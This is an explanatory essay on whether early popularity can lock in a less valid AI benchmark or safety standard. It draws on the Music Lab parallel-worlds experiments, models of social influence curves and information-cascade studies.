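# Whether popularity can lock in an inferior AI benchmark or safety standard

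## The question, its terms and the argument for lock-in

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, are both meant to measure how well a model writes software. A consists of short textbook exercises. B requires the model to repair faults in real programs, and its scores are the better guide to how a model will do in ordinary programming work. Of the first hundred people to choose between them, 51 choose A and 49 choose B, largely by luck. The next person to choose can see those numbers. If the small lead makes that person more likely to choose A, and that choice makes A more attractive to whoever comes after, A might stay ahead for good.

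Social scientists call this kind of outcome lock-in, meaning a lasting majority for the option that people would not have favoured had they chosen independently. The opposite outcome is self-correction, in which A's accidental lead shrinks until B takes over. Which outcome to expect for AI benchmarks, and for the written safety standards that outsiders use to check AI companies, depends on how people respond to each other's choices and how the AI industry works. It also depends heavily on what "weaker" means.

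### What people adopt and what depends on it

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a classic machine-learning benchmark: a problem, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. One of its examples is MNIST, which dates from 1998. A model receives a small grey image of a handwritten digit and has to name the digit. Its score is the share of images it gets right.

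Benchmarks began as a tool for researchers and their funders, but developers now also quote scores when they release a model, to impress customers and investors. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Eriksson and colleagues also expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. A poor benchmark can therefore mislead a buyer, or a regulator deciding which models need watching.

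A safety standard is a written set of requirements or procedures against which someone can check a developer's safety practice. The best-known formal example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. *AI management standard*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, recommends it to organisations of every size that develop AI, build it into products or use it to make decisions. Leading developers have also written their own standards, called frontier safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would trigger further tests or safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares these frameworks with international risk-management standards and finds that the frameworks often leave implicit the meaning of "risk" and the reasons for their thresholds.

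*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous verification of the company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by a third party with access to non-public information. Users, investors and insurers cannot inspect the company themselves, so they rely on the auditor's conclusion, which can be no better than the standard the auditor applies. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise". Standards matter even more when governments write them into law. In the EU, for example, a company that follows the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*).

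An adopter is the developer, researcher, auditor or regulator who makes the choice. An option's popularity is the share of earlier adopters who chose it, so A's popularity in the invented case is 51%.

The usual definitions of "benchmark" and "standard" both require acceptance. Eriksson and colleagues, like Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) in *BetterBench*, adapt an earlier definition on which a benchmark must, among other things, have been taken up by a community of researchers as a shared framework for comparison. The ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Under the first definition, an excellent test with no users is not a benchmark, so the question of whether a bad benchmark can shut out a good one could hardly arise. It makes more sense here to call B a benchmark however few people use it, and to count a company's own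 framework as a standard even though no recognised body approved it.

### Three meanings of "inferior"

In measurement theory, a test is inferior if it has lower validity, meaning that it measures less well what it claims to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive images contained a drain, so the test measured how well the classifier found drains. Without those images, its performance fell by more than 20%.

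Validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an influential image-recognition benchmark, with new images and the original method, models did 11 to 14% worse but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives much stronger support to claims about which model is better than to claims about how often a model will err elsewhere. A researcher who needs a ranking could therefore reasonably rely on such a benchmark, but not a regulator with an absolute threshold. So A is weaker than B only relative to a purpose, which in the invented pair is predicting how well a model will do at ordinary programming work. For a safety standard, validity is how well compliance tracks actual safety.

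Validity is also easy to confuse with good workmanship, but a clearly documented benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found large differences in quality, with serious problems in some that developers commonly use. By quality they mean that a benchmark is interpretable, usable and clear about its purpose, which helps readers judge whether it is valid.

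Experiments on social influence define quality differently. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) counts option B as higher quality if at least half of the participants would choose it when the two options are equally popular, or when they know nothing about earlier choices. He adds that B need not be objectively better. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) use the clearer term "inherent appeal" for what people would choose on their own. Some of their data comes from quiz questions, where they label the answer that fewer people gave without social information as less appealing, even if it was correct.

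Economists judge whether a technique is inferior by its total payoff. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from the economist W. Brian Arthur in which the payoff from adopting a technique depends on how many people have already adopted it. The first adopter would get 10 from technique A and 4 from technique B, so chooses A. In Arthur's model everyone afterwards does the same, even though B would have improved faster with use. After 90 adoptions of A, the next person gets 19 from it, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen B. A is inferior because the group ends up with less, although nobody made a foolish choice at the time.

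A less valid benchmark can also have the higher payoff. A crude benchmark that everybody uses may serve a field better than an excellent one that half the field ignores, because everyone can compare scores on the crude one. Economists disagree about when to call a low payoff "inefficient". Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose objections Puffert sets out, hold that a low payoff is not inefficient if correcting it would cost more than the correction would gain.

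The distinction between appeal and validity matters most for benchmarks, because the less valid benchmark may well be the more appealing one. Suppose A is less valid than B but takes an hour to run while B takes a week, or that a developer's own model does better on A and the developer wants to advertise the score. If 70 developers in 100 would pick A without knowing what anyone else had picked, then A's 70% share is the result of independent choice, not of accident or lock-in, however bad A may be. Hiding the popularity figures would not change that share. B might gain users if it were faster to run, or if a large customer insisted on seeing its scores.

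In that same situation popularity could do some good. If B, the better but less appealing benchmark, got ahead by luck and adopters followed the leader strongly enough, B could keep a majority that it would never have won on its own appeal. By the definition above this is lock-in, and the field measures its models better because of it. The four possibilities are these:

| | A is less appealing than B | A is more appealing than B |
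|---|---|---|
| A keeps a lasting majority | Lock-in, on the weaker benchmark | No lock-in: independent choice would also favour A |
| B keeps a lasting majority | No lock-in: independent choice would also favour B | Lock-in, on the better benchmark |

The worry about AI benchmarks is that A keeps its lead even though it is less valid and less appealing than B. This can happen only if most adopters can tell, at least roughly, that B is the better test, and care enough that they would choose it if other people's choices did not matter. The less this is true of AI developers, the less lock-in explains the dominance of bad benchmarks. A market that has locked in by accident is easy to confuse with one where people do not care about validity, because most people use A in both.

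### Why anyone follows a majority

An adopter might choose a popular benchmark because earlier adopters probably know something about its quality. Few people have time to examine how a benchmark was built, and 51 earlier choices in its favour are some evidence that it is good, though weaker evidence than they seem if most of those adopters were copying each other.

An adopter may also want approval. Eriksson and colleagues describe a research culture that expects researchers to report results on the dominant benchmarks, even where a more specialised one would suit the task better. A researcher who privately has a low opinion of A may still run it to avoid having to explain to a reviewer why it is missing.

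The remaining reason is that popularity can make a benchmark more useful. A score means little without others to compare it with, and the more developers report results on A, the more comparisons a new result on A makes possible. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Their standard example is a railway company, which gains by laying track of the same width as its neighbours' because trains can then run across both networks. Roberts and Ziosi point out that this technical benefit is limited in AI, since different companies' systems seldom need to work together. But adoption can still make a standard more useful in weaker ways. *Auditing AI management systems* (EVS, 2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Once auditors have invested in meeting those requirements, the next company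 has a reason to choose ISO/IEC 42001 over a rival standard that has no auditors yet.

Two thought experiments help to separate these motives. If adopters were certain that B is more valid, those who followed the crowd for information would switch to B. If their choices were secret, those who wanted approval would also be free to switch. Adopters who need comparable scores would keep choosing A in both cases, and would be right to do so as long as the others did. A lead that rests on usefulness is therefore harder to dislodge with criticism than one that rests on ignorance or a desire for approval.

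The difference also limits how far laboratory findings apply to benchmarks. Van de Rijt confines his study to settings in which participants learn from other people's choices or feel pressure to conform to them, and in which an option does not lose value by being unpopular. If developers choose benchmarks mainly for comparability, evidence from such settings leaves out the strongest influence on their choices.

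### The argument

The argument that a weaker benchmark could keep a narrow lead starts from the assumption that A is less appealing than B as well as less valid.

1. Adopters respond to popularity: the more earlier adopters have chosen an option, the likelier the next one is to choose it.
2. Near an even split, this response is strong enough to outweigh the difference in appeal between A and B.
3. Adopters must in effect pick one of the two.
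4. Nothing outside the process removes the leader.

Therefore a narrow lead for A, even an accidental one, can become permanent.

The conclusion uses the word "can" because luck still plays a part. B might have gotten ahead early instead, and while only a few people have chosen, a handful of new choices can reverse the order. The same argument applies to safety standards.

Premise 1 is the least controversial in general but is hard to establish for AI. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which only some participants see what others have chosen, such as the music-market experiments with song downloads. Records of which benchmarks developers use are weaker evidence, because if nine developers in ten report scores on A, they may have copied each other or each found A convenient. Asking them is one way to find out. For standards it may be the only way at present, since Roberts and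 Ziosi could find no public dataset showing who adopts which standards and interviewed 50 experts instead.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose that at an exactly even split, 45 adopters in 100 would choose A and 55 would choose B, a difference in appeal of ten percentage points. Now suppose A's share rises to 51%. If the next adopters choose A with a probability of 46%, they have responded to popularity, as premise 1 requires, but A's share will still fall because newcomers choose A less often than earlier adopters did. B will soon be ahead. If the probability instead jumps to 56% as soon as A is ahead, newcomers choose A more often than earlier adopters did, and A's share climbs towards 56%. It can settle there, so A can hold a permanent lead without becoming a monopoly.

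Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the term "marginal majority effect" for such a jump when an option moves from just behind to just ahead. Their influence curve shows the probability that the next adopter chooses an option at each level of its popularity. A gradual response that becomes strong only when A is far ahead would not protect a lead of 51 to 49.

To test premise 2, a researcher needs many observed choices close to the even split and, to measure appeal, a control group that chooses without seeing what others chose. Experiments can supply both. The AI industry has no control group, because developers read each other's announcements. Anyone who applies the premise to AI has to estimate appeal indirectly, for instance from what each benchmark costs to run or from which tests developers use for internal decisions that they don't advertise.

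The obvious difficulty with premise 3 is that developers can use more than one benchmark. If every developer reports both A and B, both have full adoption and there is no winner to lock in. The phrase "in effect" allows for subtler kinds of exclusivity. For example, a developer may run twenty benchmarks but put only one in the headline, or a regulator may write a single test into a rule. Release reports, leaderboards and compliance records can show whether adopting A makes people drop B or just add A to a list. Companies can also adopt more than one standard. CEPA, a policy institute, expects them to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the overlapping European standard, because the first brings an internationally recognised certificate and the second a presumption of compliance with EU law. It adds that small vendors may struggle with the cost of doing both, so premise 3 could be true of small companies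 even if it is false of large ones.

Premise 4 is a historical claim, so the evidence for or against it is mostly about how long benchmarks and standards last and what ends their use. Benchmarks can fall out of use through saturation, when leading models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, and popularity can't make it useful again for ranking the best models. Standards more often depend on the authority behind them. In October 2025 the Australian government published simplified guidance to succeed its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Terms and definitions*. Interested parties can also intervene. For example, a company that owns B can give it away until enough people use it.

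Older technologies provide longer records. Economists who study path dependence, the way early events shape lasting outcomes, have argued for decades over whether particular standards survived because they were good enough or because no one could organise a change. Puffert describes one such case, railway gauges. The most common gauge in the world comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. It has outlasted all the equipment that first used it, although engineers have usually preferred a wider track.

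## What the music-market experiments found

Researchers can't rerun the history of railway gauges to find out whether a wider track might have won, but they can run several copies of a small market at once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Every copy had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so if different songs won in different copies, the songs themselves could not explain the difference.

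The experiments give strong evidence for premise 1 of the lock-in argument, that people respond to popularity. They bear less directly on premise 2, that this response can outweigh a difference in appeal, because their design did not center on a close contest between two rivals.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

The songs came from a site where musicians posted their own work. The researchers left out bands that had toured widely or already drawn much traffic, and two experts on popular music did not recognise any of the remaining names. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, received no reward except the music.

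Each visitor saw a menu of 48 band names and song titles. Clicking on a title played the song. The listener rated it from one to five stars, decided whether to download it, and went back to the menu to try another song or leave. A random fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names and titles. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and nobody knew that other worlds existed. Each world received about 700 visitors and the independent group about 1,400. Salganik and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who had heard about a particular song from a friend, since friends could have carried information from one world to another.

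A song's share of downloads in the independent group measures its appeal, called "quality" in the 2006 paper. Differences between the eight worlds show how much luck mattered.

The researchers ran the design twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a different random order for each visitor, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. In experiment 2, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, except for independent visitors, who saw the column in random order. Sorting made popularity much more noticeable, but it also gave the leading songs the best places on the screen.

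The first outcome the researchers measured was inequality in the songs' market shares. A song's market share is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world, so with 48 songs the average share is about 2.1%. The Gini coefficient is the average difference in share between two randomly chosen songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and approaches 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads. With a Gini of 0.5, two randomly chosen songs differ by about 2.1 percentage points on average.

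They also measured unpredictability. For each song, they averaged the difference in market share between two worlds over all 28 pairs of worlds. The market's unpredictability is the mean of these averages over the 48 songs. There was only one independent group, so they split it in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves to measure how much the choices of two groups of about 700 people differ by chance when nobody influences anybody.

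*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the figures for listening and inequality. The figures for unpredictability come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the data.

| | Experiment 1: random grid | Experiment 2: list sorted by downloads |
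|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.008 | 0.0127 |

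In both experiments, every influence world was more unequal than the independent group, and every world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world with a grid. With a sorted list, a typical song's share differed by about 1.3 percentage points from one world to another, compared with 0.4 points between two halves of the independent group. The 1.3-point difference is large relative to the average share of 2.1%. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the list than with the grid, an increase that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference between influenced and independent visitors was clear in each experiment.

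More appealing songs still did better on average across the eight worlds, and in any single world the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Apart from that, Salganik and colleagues write, "almost any other result is possible". In Princeton University's *Web of possibilities* (2008), Salganik mentions a song that came first in one world and 40th out of 48 in another. The ranks of songs in the middle varied most. Salganik and colleagues expected that a set of songs closer in quality would produce even less predictable winners, though they did not test this. Two nearly equal benchmarks would be an extreme case of such a set.

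Early visitors had a lot of influence when the list was sorted. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used the original data to compare how well a song's appeal and its share among the first 30 visitors to a world predicted its success with later visitors. The early share predicted success better in the sorted worlds, while appeal did so in the grid worlds.

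Salganik and Watts measured how well a song's appeal predicts its success in a particular sorted world. Compared with guessing that all songs would have equal shares, knowing every song's share in the independent group would reduce the total error by only 16%. This figure somewhat overstates the role of luck, because social influence also widens the gap between hits and flops, so a forecaster who ranked the songs correctly would still get their shares wrong.

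### Other participants and other materials

Because teenagers may be unusually keen to follow each other, Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 participants who were older, more often male and more international. They recruited them by emailing people who had taken part in an unrelated study. The experiment used the sorted list, with two influence worlds and one independent group. Success was again more unequal and less predictable where visitors could see the counts, but the winners changed. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery", which had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier sorted worlds, came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Shares from an influence world in one experiment were nearly useless for predicting those in the other. Using them reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other.

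The pattern also appears outside music. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) had visitors vote for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals. Success was again unequal and unpredictable when people could see earlier votes.

Hashemi and colleagues replaced the human visitors with language models. They ran 13 models through the parallel-worlds design, with 168,480 simulated participants who each had an invented age, nationality and taste in music. Every participant chose four of 48 machine-written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Seeing the counts changed each model's recommendations. By a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times as large as the human one when songs were in random order and four times as large when the list was sorted. More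 capable models generally shifted less. The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much more easily the models follow a crowd, because the humans had listened to different songs and downloaded them.

### An upside-down ranking

In all these experiments, the leading songs' download counts were real, even if luck had helped produce them. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false lead could become real. They let visitors produce a genuine ranking, then inverted it in two of three influence worlds, so that the most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. One song with 10 real downloads appeared with 31. The remaining world kept the true counts. After the switch, each new download raised the song's displayed count as usual. The study had 12,207 participants, 9,996 of whom arrived after the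 switch.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market never settled into the reverse of the true ranking. Popularity still followed appeal less closely than it would have without the manipulation.

The false ranking also reduced total downloads. By the figures in Salganik (2008), *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, visitors downloaded 1.44 songs each in the world with true counts and about 1.09 in each of the inverted worlds, a drop of 24%. In the inverted worlds, they listened to fewer songs and downloaded a smaller proportion of what they heard. Visitors who saw no counts downloaded 1.27 songs each. An accurate ranking thus seems to have helped people find music they liked, while a false one was worse for them than no ranking. But there was only one world with true counts and two with inverted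 ones, so luck may account for part of the difference.

The best songs recovered even after the experimenters inverted the whole ranking, a far bigger disturbance than a lead of 51 to 49. This counts against the idea that any accidental leader is safe. But a song apparently needed a large advantage in appeal to recover. That would be fairly reassuring if appeal were the same as merit, because luck could then only reorder options of similar merit. Two benchmarks, however, can be about equally appealing and differ greatly in validity, so luck could still put the less valid one ahead.

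### Popularity decides what people try

Visitors to Music Lab first decided whether to play a song, knowing little more than its title and download count, and after hearing it they decided whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues reproduced the results fairly well with a model in which popularity affects only the decision to play.

In the model, the chance that the next listener plays a given song is proportional to

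v × (αa + d)

where v is the visibility of the song's place on the screen, a is the attraction of its title (its share of plays in the independent group), d is its number of downloads so far, and α is a constant. After playing the song, the listener downloads it with a fixed probability q, which differs from song to song. Krumme and colleagues call q the song's quality and, confusingly, use "appeal" for a.

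The constant α works like a number of imaginary downloads, divided among the songs at the start in proportion to how attractive their titles are. The best-fitting value was 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted list. Each world had about 1,000 real downloads by the end of the experiment, so titles in the grid still had nearly as much weight as download counts. In the sorted list, the counts outweighed the titles after the first 200 downloads.

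A song's count rises only when someone downloads it, so a song that many people try and reject gains nothing. Good songs gain downloads as more people try them. Even when listeners follow popularity, the counts can therefore still partly reflect quality, provided that people try the good songs at all.

The evidence that popularity does not affect the second decision at all is weaker. Krumme and colleagues note that the appeal of a song's title was almost uncorrelated with its download rate in the independent group. But those listeners never saw any counts, so their behaviour cannot show whether a high count makes a song sound better. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct test in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*. They showed people ten science news stories in different positions, with and without signs of popularity, and checked whether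 those who opened a story recommended it equally often. They detected no difference for any story, but with about 160 readers per story they could easily have missed a small effect. It seems safe to conclude that popularity mainly affected what people tried.

There is some evidence that popularity matters less to people who try more of the options. The older participants in the 2009 paper listened to about twice as many songs as the teenagers, and their worlds seem to have differed less from each other. Salganik and Watts suspect that these participants heard so many songs that the good ones were bound to be noticed. A laboratory study by Antenore and others, described by Epstein and colleagues, gave every participant time to try all ten songs and found no effect of social influence. Abeliuk and colleagues also offered ten items but asked each participant to read just one, and popularity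 had a strong effect. The studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that limiting the number of options does little to reduce the influence of popularity unless people examine those options. An adopter choosing between A and B is better off running both than reading about both and running only the popular one.

Krumme and colleagues also used their model to simulate a much longer experiment, with 100,000 plays instead of about 2,500. In the sorted version, downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays, because listeners increasingly found the better songs. Unpredictability fell by only about a third, to 0.0083, compared with a 99% fall in simulated markets without visible counts. So in the model, listeners can get better at finding good songs while the winners still depend heavily on early luck. Real listeners might behave differently, since the model assumes that people respond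 to the counts the same way however long the market runs.

### Sorting by quality instead

The sorted list in experiment 2 gave the leading song both a high count and a high place on the page. Epstein and colleagues summarise follow-up work by Hogg and Lerman, which found that position has about twice as much effect as social influence. The page's designer can change the songs' positions, and Abeliuk and colleagues tested the effects of doing so.

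The experiment's 1,621 participants saw ten science stories in one column, read one, and could recommend it. The experiment compared four ways of displaying the stories, with four separate worlds of about 100 people for each. Popularity ranking put the stories with the most recommendations first. Quality ranking ordered them by recommendation rate, the share of a story's readers who recommended it. A story with 8 recommendations from 10 readers would therefore rank above one with 20 from 50. Some participants also saw a bar beside each story showing how many recommendations it had.

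| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Average share of the top story | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommendations first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest recommendation rate first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the page ranked stories by popularity, a different story won in each of the four worlds. Two of the winners had low recommendation rates, and each was the first story anyone recommended in its world. When the page still showed popularity bars but sorted stories by recommendation rate, only two stories ever won, both of them good, and outcomes were significantly more predictable. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence need not make a market unpredictable, and that much depends on how the page uses it.

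*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) gives a theoretical argument for the same policy. It shows that when a market of the Music Lab type ranks its products by quality, the best product almost surely ends up with the entire market, and that this happens sooner when buyers follow the crowd.

Ranking by quality requires someone to know the quality. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated it by pooling readers' decisions from all the worlds, so an unlucky start in one world had little effect on a story's estimated quality. A real market has only one history, so decisions can't be pooled in this way. Their experiment was also small. They calculate that they would have needed 50 worlds per policy to detect a difference like the one they saw between quality ranking with and without the bars. A list of benchmarks sorted by recommendation rate would also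 favour the ones that users like, which need not be the most valid.

### How far the results carry over

Visitors to Music Lab could download as many of the 48 songs as they liked, and more than half downloaded none. The songs competed for attention, but downloading one did not mean giving up another, so premise 3 of the argument did not hold there. With 48 songs there is also no real equivalent of a lasting majority, and the closest is a song whose rank stays far above its appeal.

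Participants made their decisions once and had no later chance to revise them, so a download stayed in the count even if someone tired of the song the next day. A developer, by contrast, can drop a benchmark from its next release. Participants also gained nothing by picking the same song as everyone else. They saw an anonymous download count, which Krumme and colleagues conclude served purely as information. The desire for approval therefore gave participants little reason to follow the majority, and increasing returns to adoption gave them none. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

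Salganik and colleagues thought the experiments had run long enough, because both the Gini coefficient and the unpredictability measure had levelled off before the end. But these measures summarize all 48 songs, and the Gini coefficient would not change if the first and tenth songs swapped places. Download counts are also cumulative, so the totals are slow to reflect a change in what visitors choose. A later reanalysis of the same data separated early downloads from late ones and found that the late ones followed the songs' appeal more closely. Seven hundred visitors per world were enough for a song to reach the top by luck, but too few to show whether it would have stayed there.

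## When popular mistakes correct themselves

An option that gets ahead by luck stays ahead only if enough new adopters keep choosing it. Van de Rijt makes this condition exact. The less appealing option, A, can lock in only if it reaches a majority share at which newcomers choose it at least as often as their predecessors did.

### The curve and the diagonal

An influence curve shows this comparison by plotting the probability that the next adopter chooses A against A's current share. The two are equal along the diagonal. A's share tends to grow where the curve is above the diagonal and shrink where it is below. The lock-in region is the part of the graph on or above the diagonal where A has a majority.

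Where the curve meets the diagonal, newcomers choose A exactly as often as earlier adopters did, so A's share tends to stay the same. This resting point is stable if small deviations from it shrink. That happens when newcomers choose A less often than its current share if that share is slightly above the resting point, and more often if it is slightly below. If small deviations grow instead, the resting point is unstable. Lasting lock-in therefore requires a stable resting point where A's share is above 50%.

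In van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose A independently, but 95% of the first adopters happen to choose it. Newcomers balance their own preference against the majority's, so 55% of them choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once there are as many newcomers as early adopters, A's displayed share is 75%, the average of 95% and 55%. By the same halfway rule, 45% of the next group choose A. If that group is as large as all the earlier ones combined, the share falls to 60%, and one more such round brings it just below 49%. B is now ahead, even though popularity influenced every group. Under this rule, A's share stops changing only at 15%, so in the long run A ends up with the share it would have had without any influence.

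This correction requires many adopters. If the accident involved 100 adopters, B overtakes only after several hundred more have chosen. A field with thirty adopters could have the same influence curve but too few adopters for B to overtake.

The halfway rule is a straight line, which can cross the diagonal only once. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use an S-shaped curve instead, on the assumption that people respond disproportionately to majorities. With the settings they use throughout, the probability that the next adopter chooses A is

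(1 − w) × i + w × s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

where i is the share who would choose A independently, s is A's current share, and w is the weight that people give to other people's choices. If i is 30%, lock-in becomes possible only when w exceeds about 0.73. At a weight of 0.8 there are stable resting points near 6% and 83%, and an unstable one near 57%. A lead of 51 to 49 for A would still tend to disappear, but an early run of luck that took A well past 57% would tend to carry it to 83%.

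Even when neither option is more appealing, one gains a lasting lead only if adopters follow each other strongly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives an example in which each adopter asks three randomly chosen predecessors and follows the majority with a fixed probability. An even split remains stable until that probability exceeds 5/6. At 9/10, one option ends up with about 85% of the market, and which one it is depends on chance.

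### Information cascades

Economic theory gives a reason to expect even perfectly rational people to follow others this strongly. An information cascade occurs when people do best to act on what others have chosen, whatever their own information suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. They could be playing a common laboratory game in which an urn contains either six blue balls and three red ones or the reverse. Each player privately looks at one randomly drawn ball and then publicly guesses which mix the urn contains.

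Ann sees a blue ball and guesses the mostly blue urn. Bob can infer what she saw. If his ball is blue, he makes the same guess. If it is red, the two balls cancel out and he may as well toss a coin. Suppose he also guesses blue. Carol now knows that Ann saw blue and that Bob probably did, so she should guess blue even if her own ball is red. Because she would guess blue either way, the next player can't learn anything about her ball from her guess. That player and everyone afterwards are in the same position as Carol, so a hundred people may guess blue based on two balls.

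If each private signal is right with probability p, and undecided players toss a coin, the chance that the eventual cascade is right is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

In the urn game p is two thirds, which gives 71%. A player who relied only on their own ball would be right 67% of the time. If the players could see each other's balls, a large group would almost certainly find the right answer.

Real players follow the crowd less consistently than theory predicts. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran the game with sequences of 20 or 40 players, using this urn and a less informative one with a five-to-four split. In theory, nearly every sequence should have ended in a single unbroken cascade, but only 17 of 206 shorter sequences and 8 of 116 longer ones did. Of the players who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so their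 guesses gave later players new information. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it more than 21% of the time, whereas a broken correct cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Usually the same cascade re-formed, so mistakes did get corrected, but slowly.

One explanation is that people trust their own information too much. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, whereas a rational player would do so at anything above even odds. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that he estimated quantities the players already knew, such as how reliable the signals were, and that this can make rational players look irrational. If Weizsäcker is right, the stubborn players lost money but helped the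 others, because their guesses revealed their own signals.

Even a rational cascade is fragile, because everyone in it knows it is based on little evidence. A single public signal can break it, even one no more informative than the ball one player draws. If developers use benchmark A only because they assume others have checked it, one published check with a bad result might end A's lead.

### Earlier experiments on the same graph

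Van de Rijt reanalysed several experiments in which people saw that a majority favoured an option that was no better than its rival, or plainly worse. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. In a wine tasting, participants saw invented ratings that favoured the wine with vinegar added, then compared it with the same wine without vinegar. The petition and crowdfunding studies compared options of equal quality, and van de Rijt converted their signing and donation rates into shares.

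| Experiment | Popularity of the favoured option | Next participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Asch, unanimous wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| Asch, one person answers correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urn game, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Urn game, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding project with four early donations, against one with a single donation | 80% | 66% |
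| Wine with vinegar, against the same wine without it | 88% | 17% |

Every result lies below the diagonal, so in each case the false lead would have begun to shrink. This is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. At 100% popularity, one person who disagrees is enough to put the result below the diagonal. On the S-shaped curve with a weight of 0.8, an option with a 93% share would attract about 86% of newcomers, which is also below the diagonal. Its share would then stop falling at 83%. Van de Rijt recognises that a correction could stall like this before the better option takes over.

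The music experiments come closer to showing a complete correction. One analysis split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, then measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the ranking among visitors who saw no download counts. In experiment 1, which displayed the songs in a random grid, the later half matched more closely in all eight worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. In experiment 2, which listed the songs by downloads, the later half matched more closely in seven of eight worlds, and the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

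A correlation of 1 was not achievable, because a few hundred visitors' choices are a noisy measure of appeal. Random samples of downloads by visitors who saw no counts gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 for the second halves of the two experiments. Late visitors to the grid were therefore choosing almost as if nobody had influenced them, while those in the sorted worlds still showed more influence. In the one world where the match got worse, a song with little success elsewhere beat, in both halves, the song that won every other world. This could be lock-in or noise, and one case is not enough to tell which.

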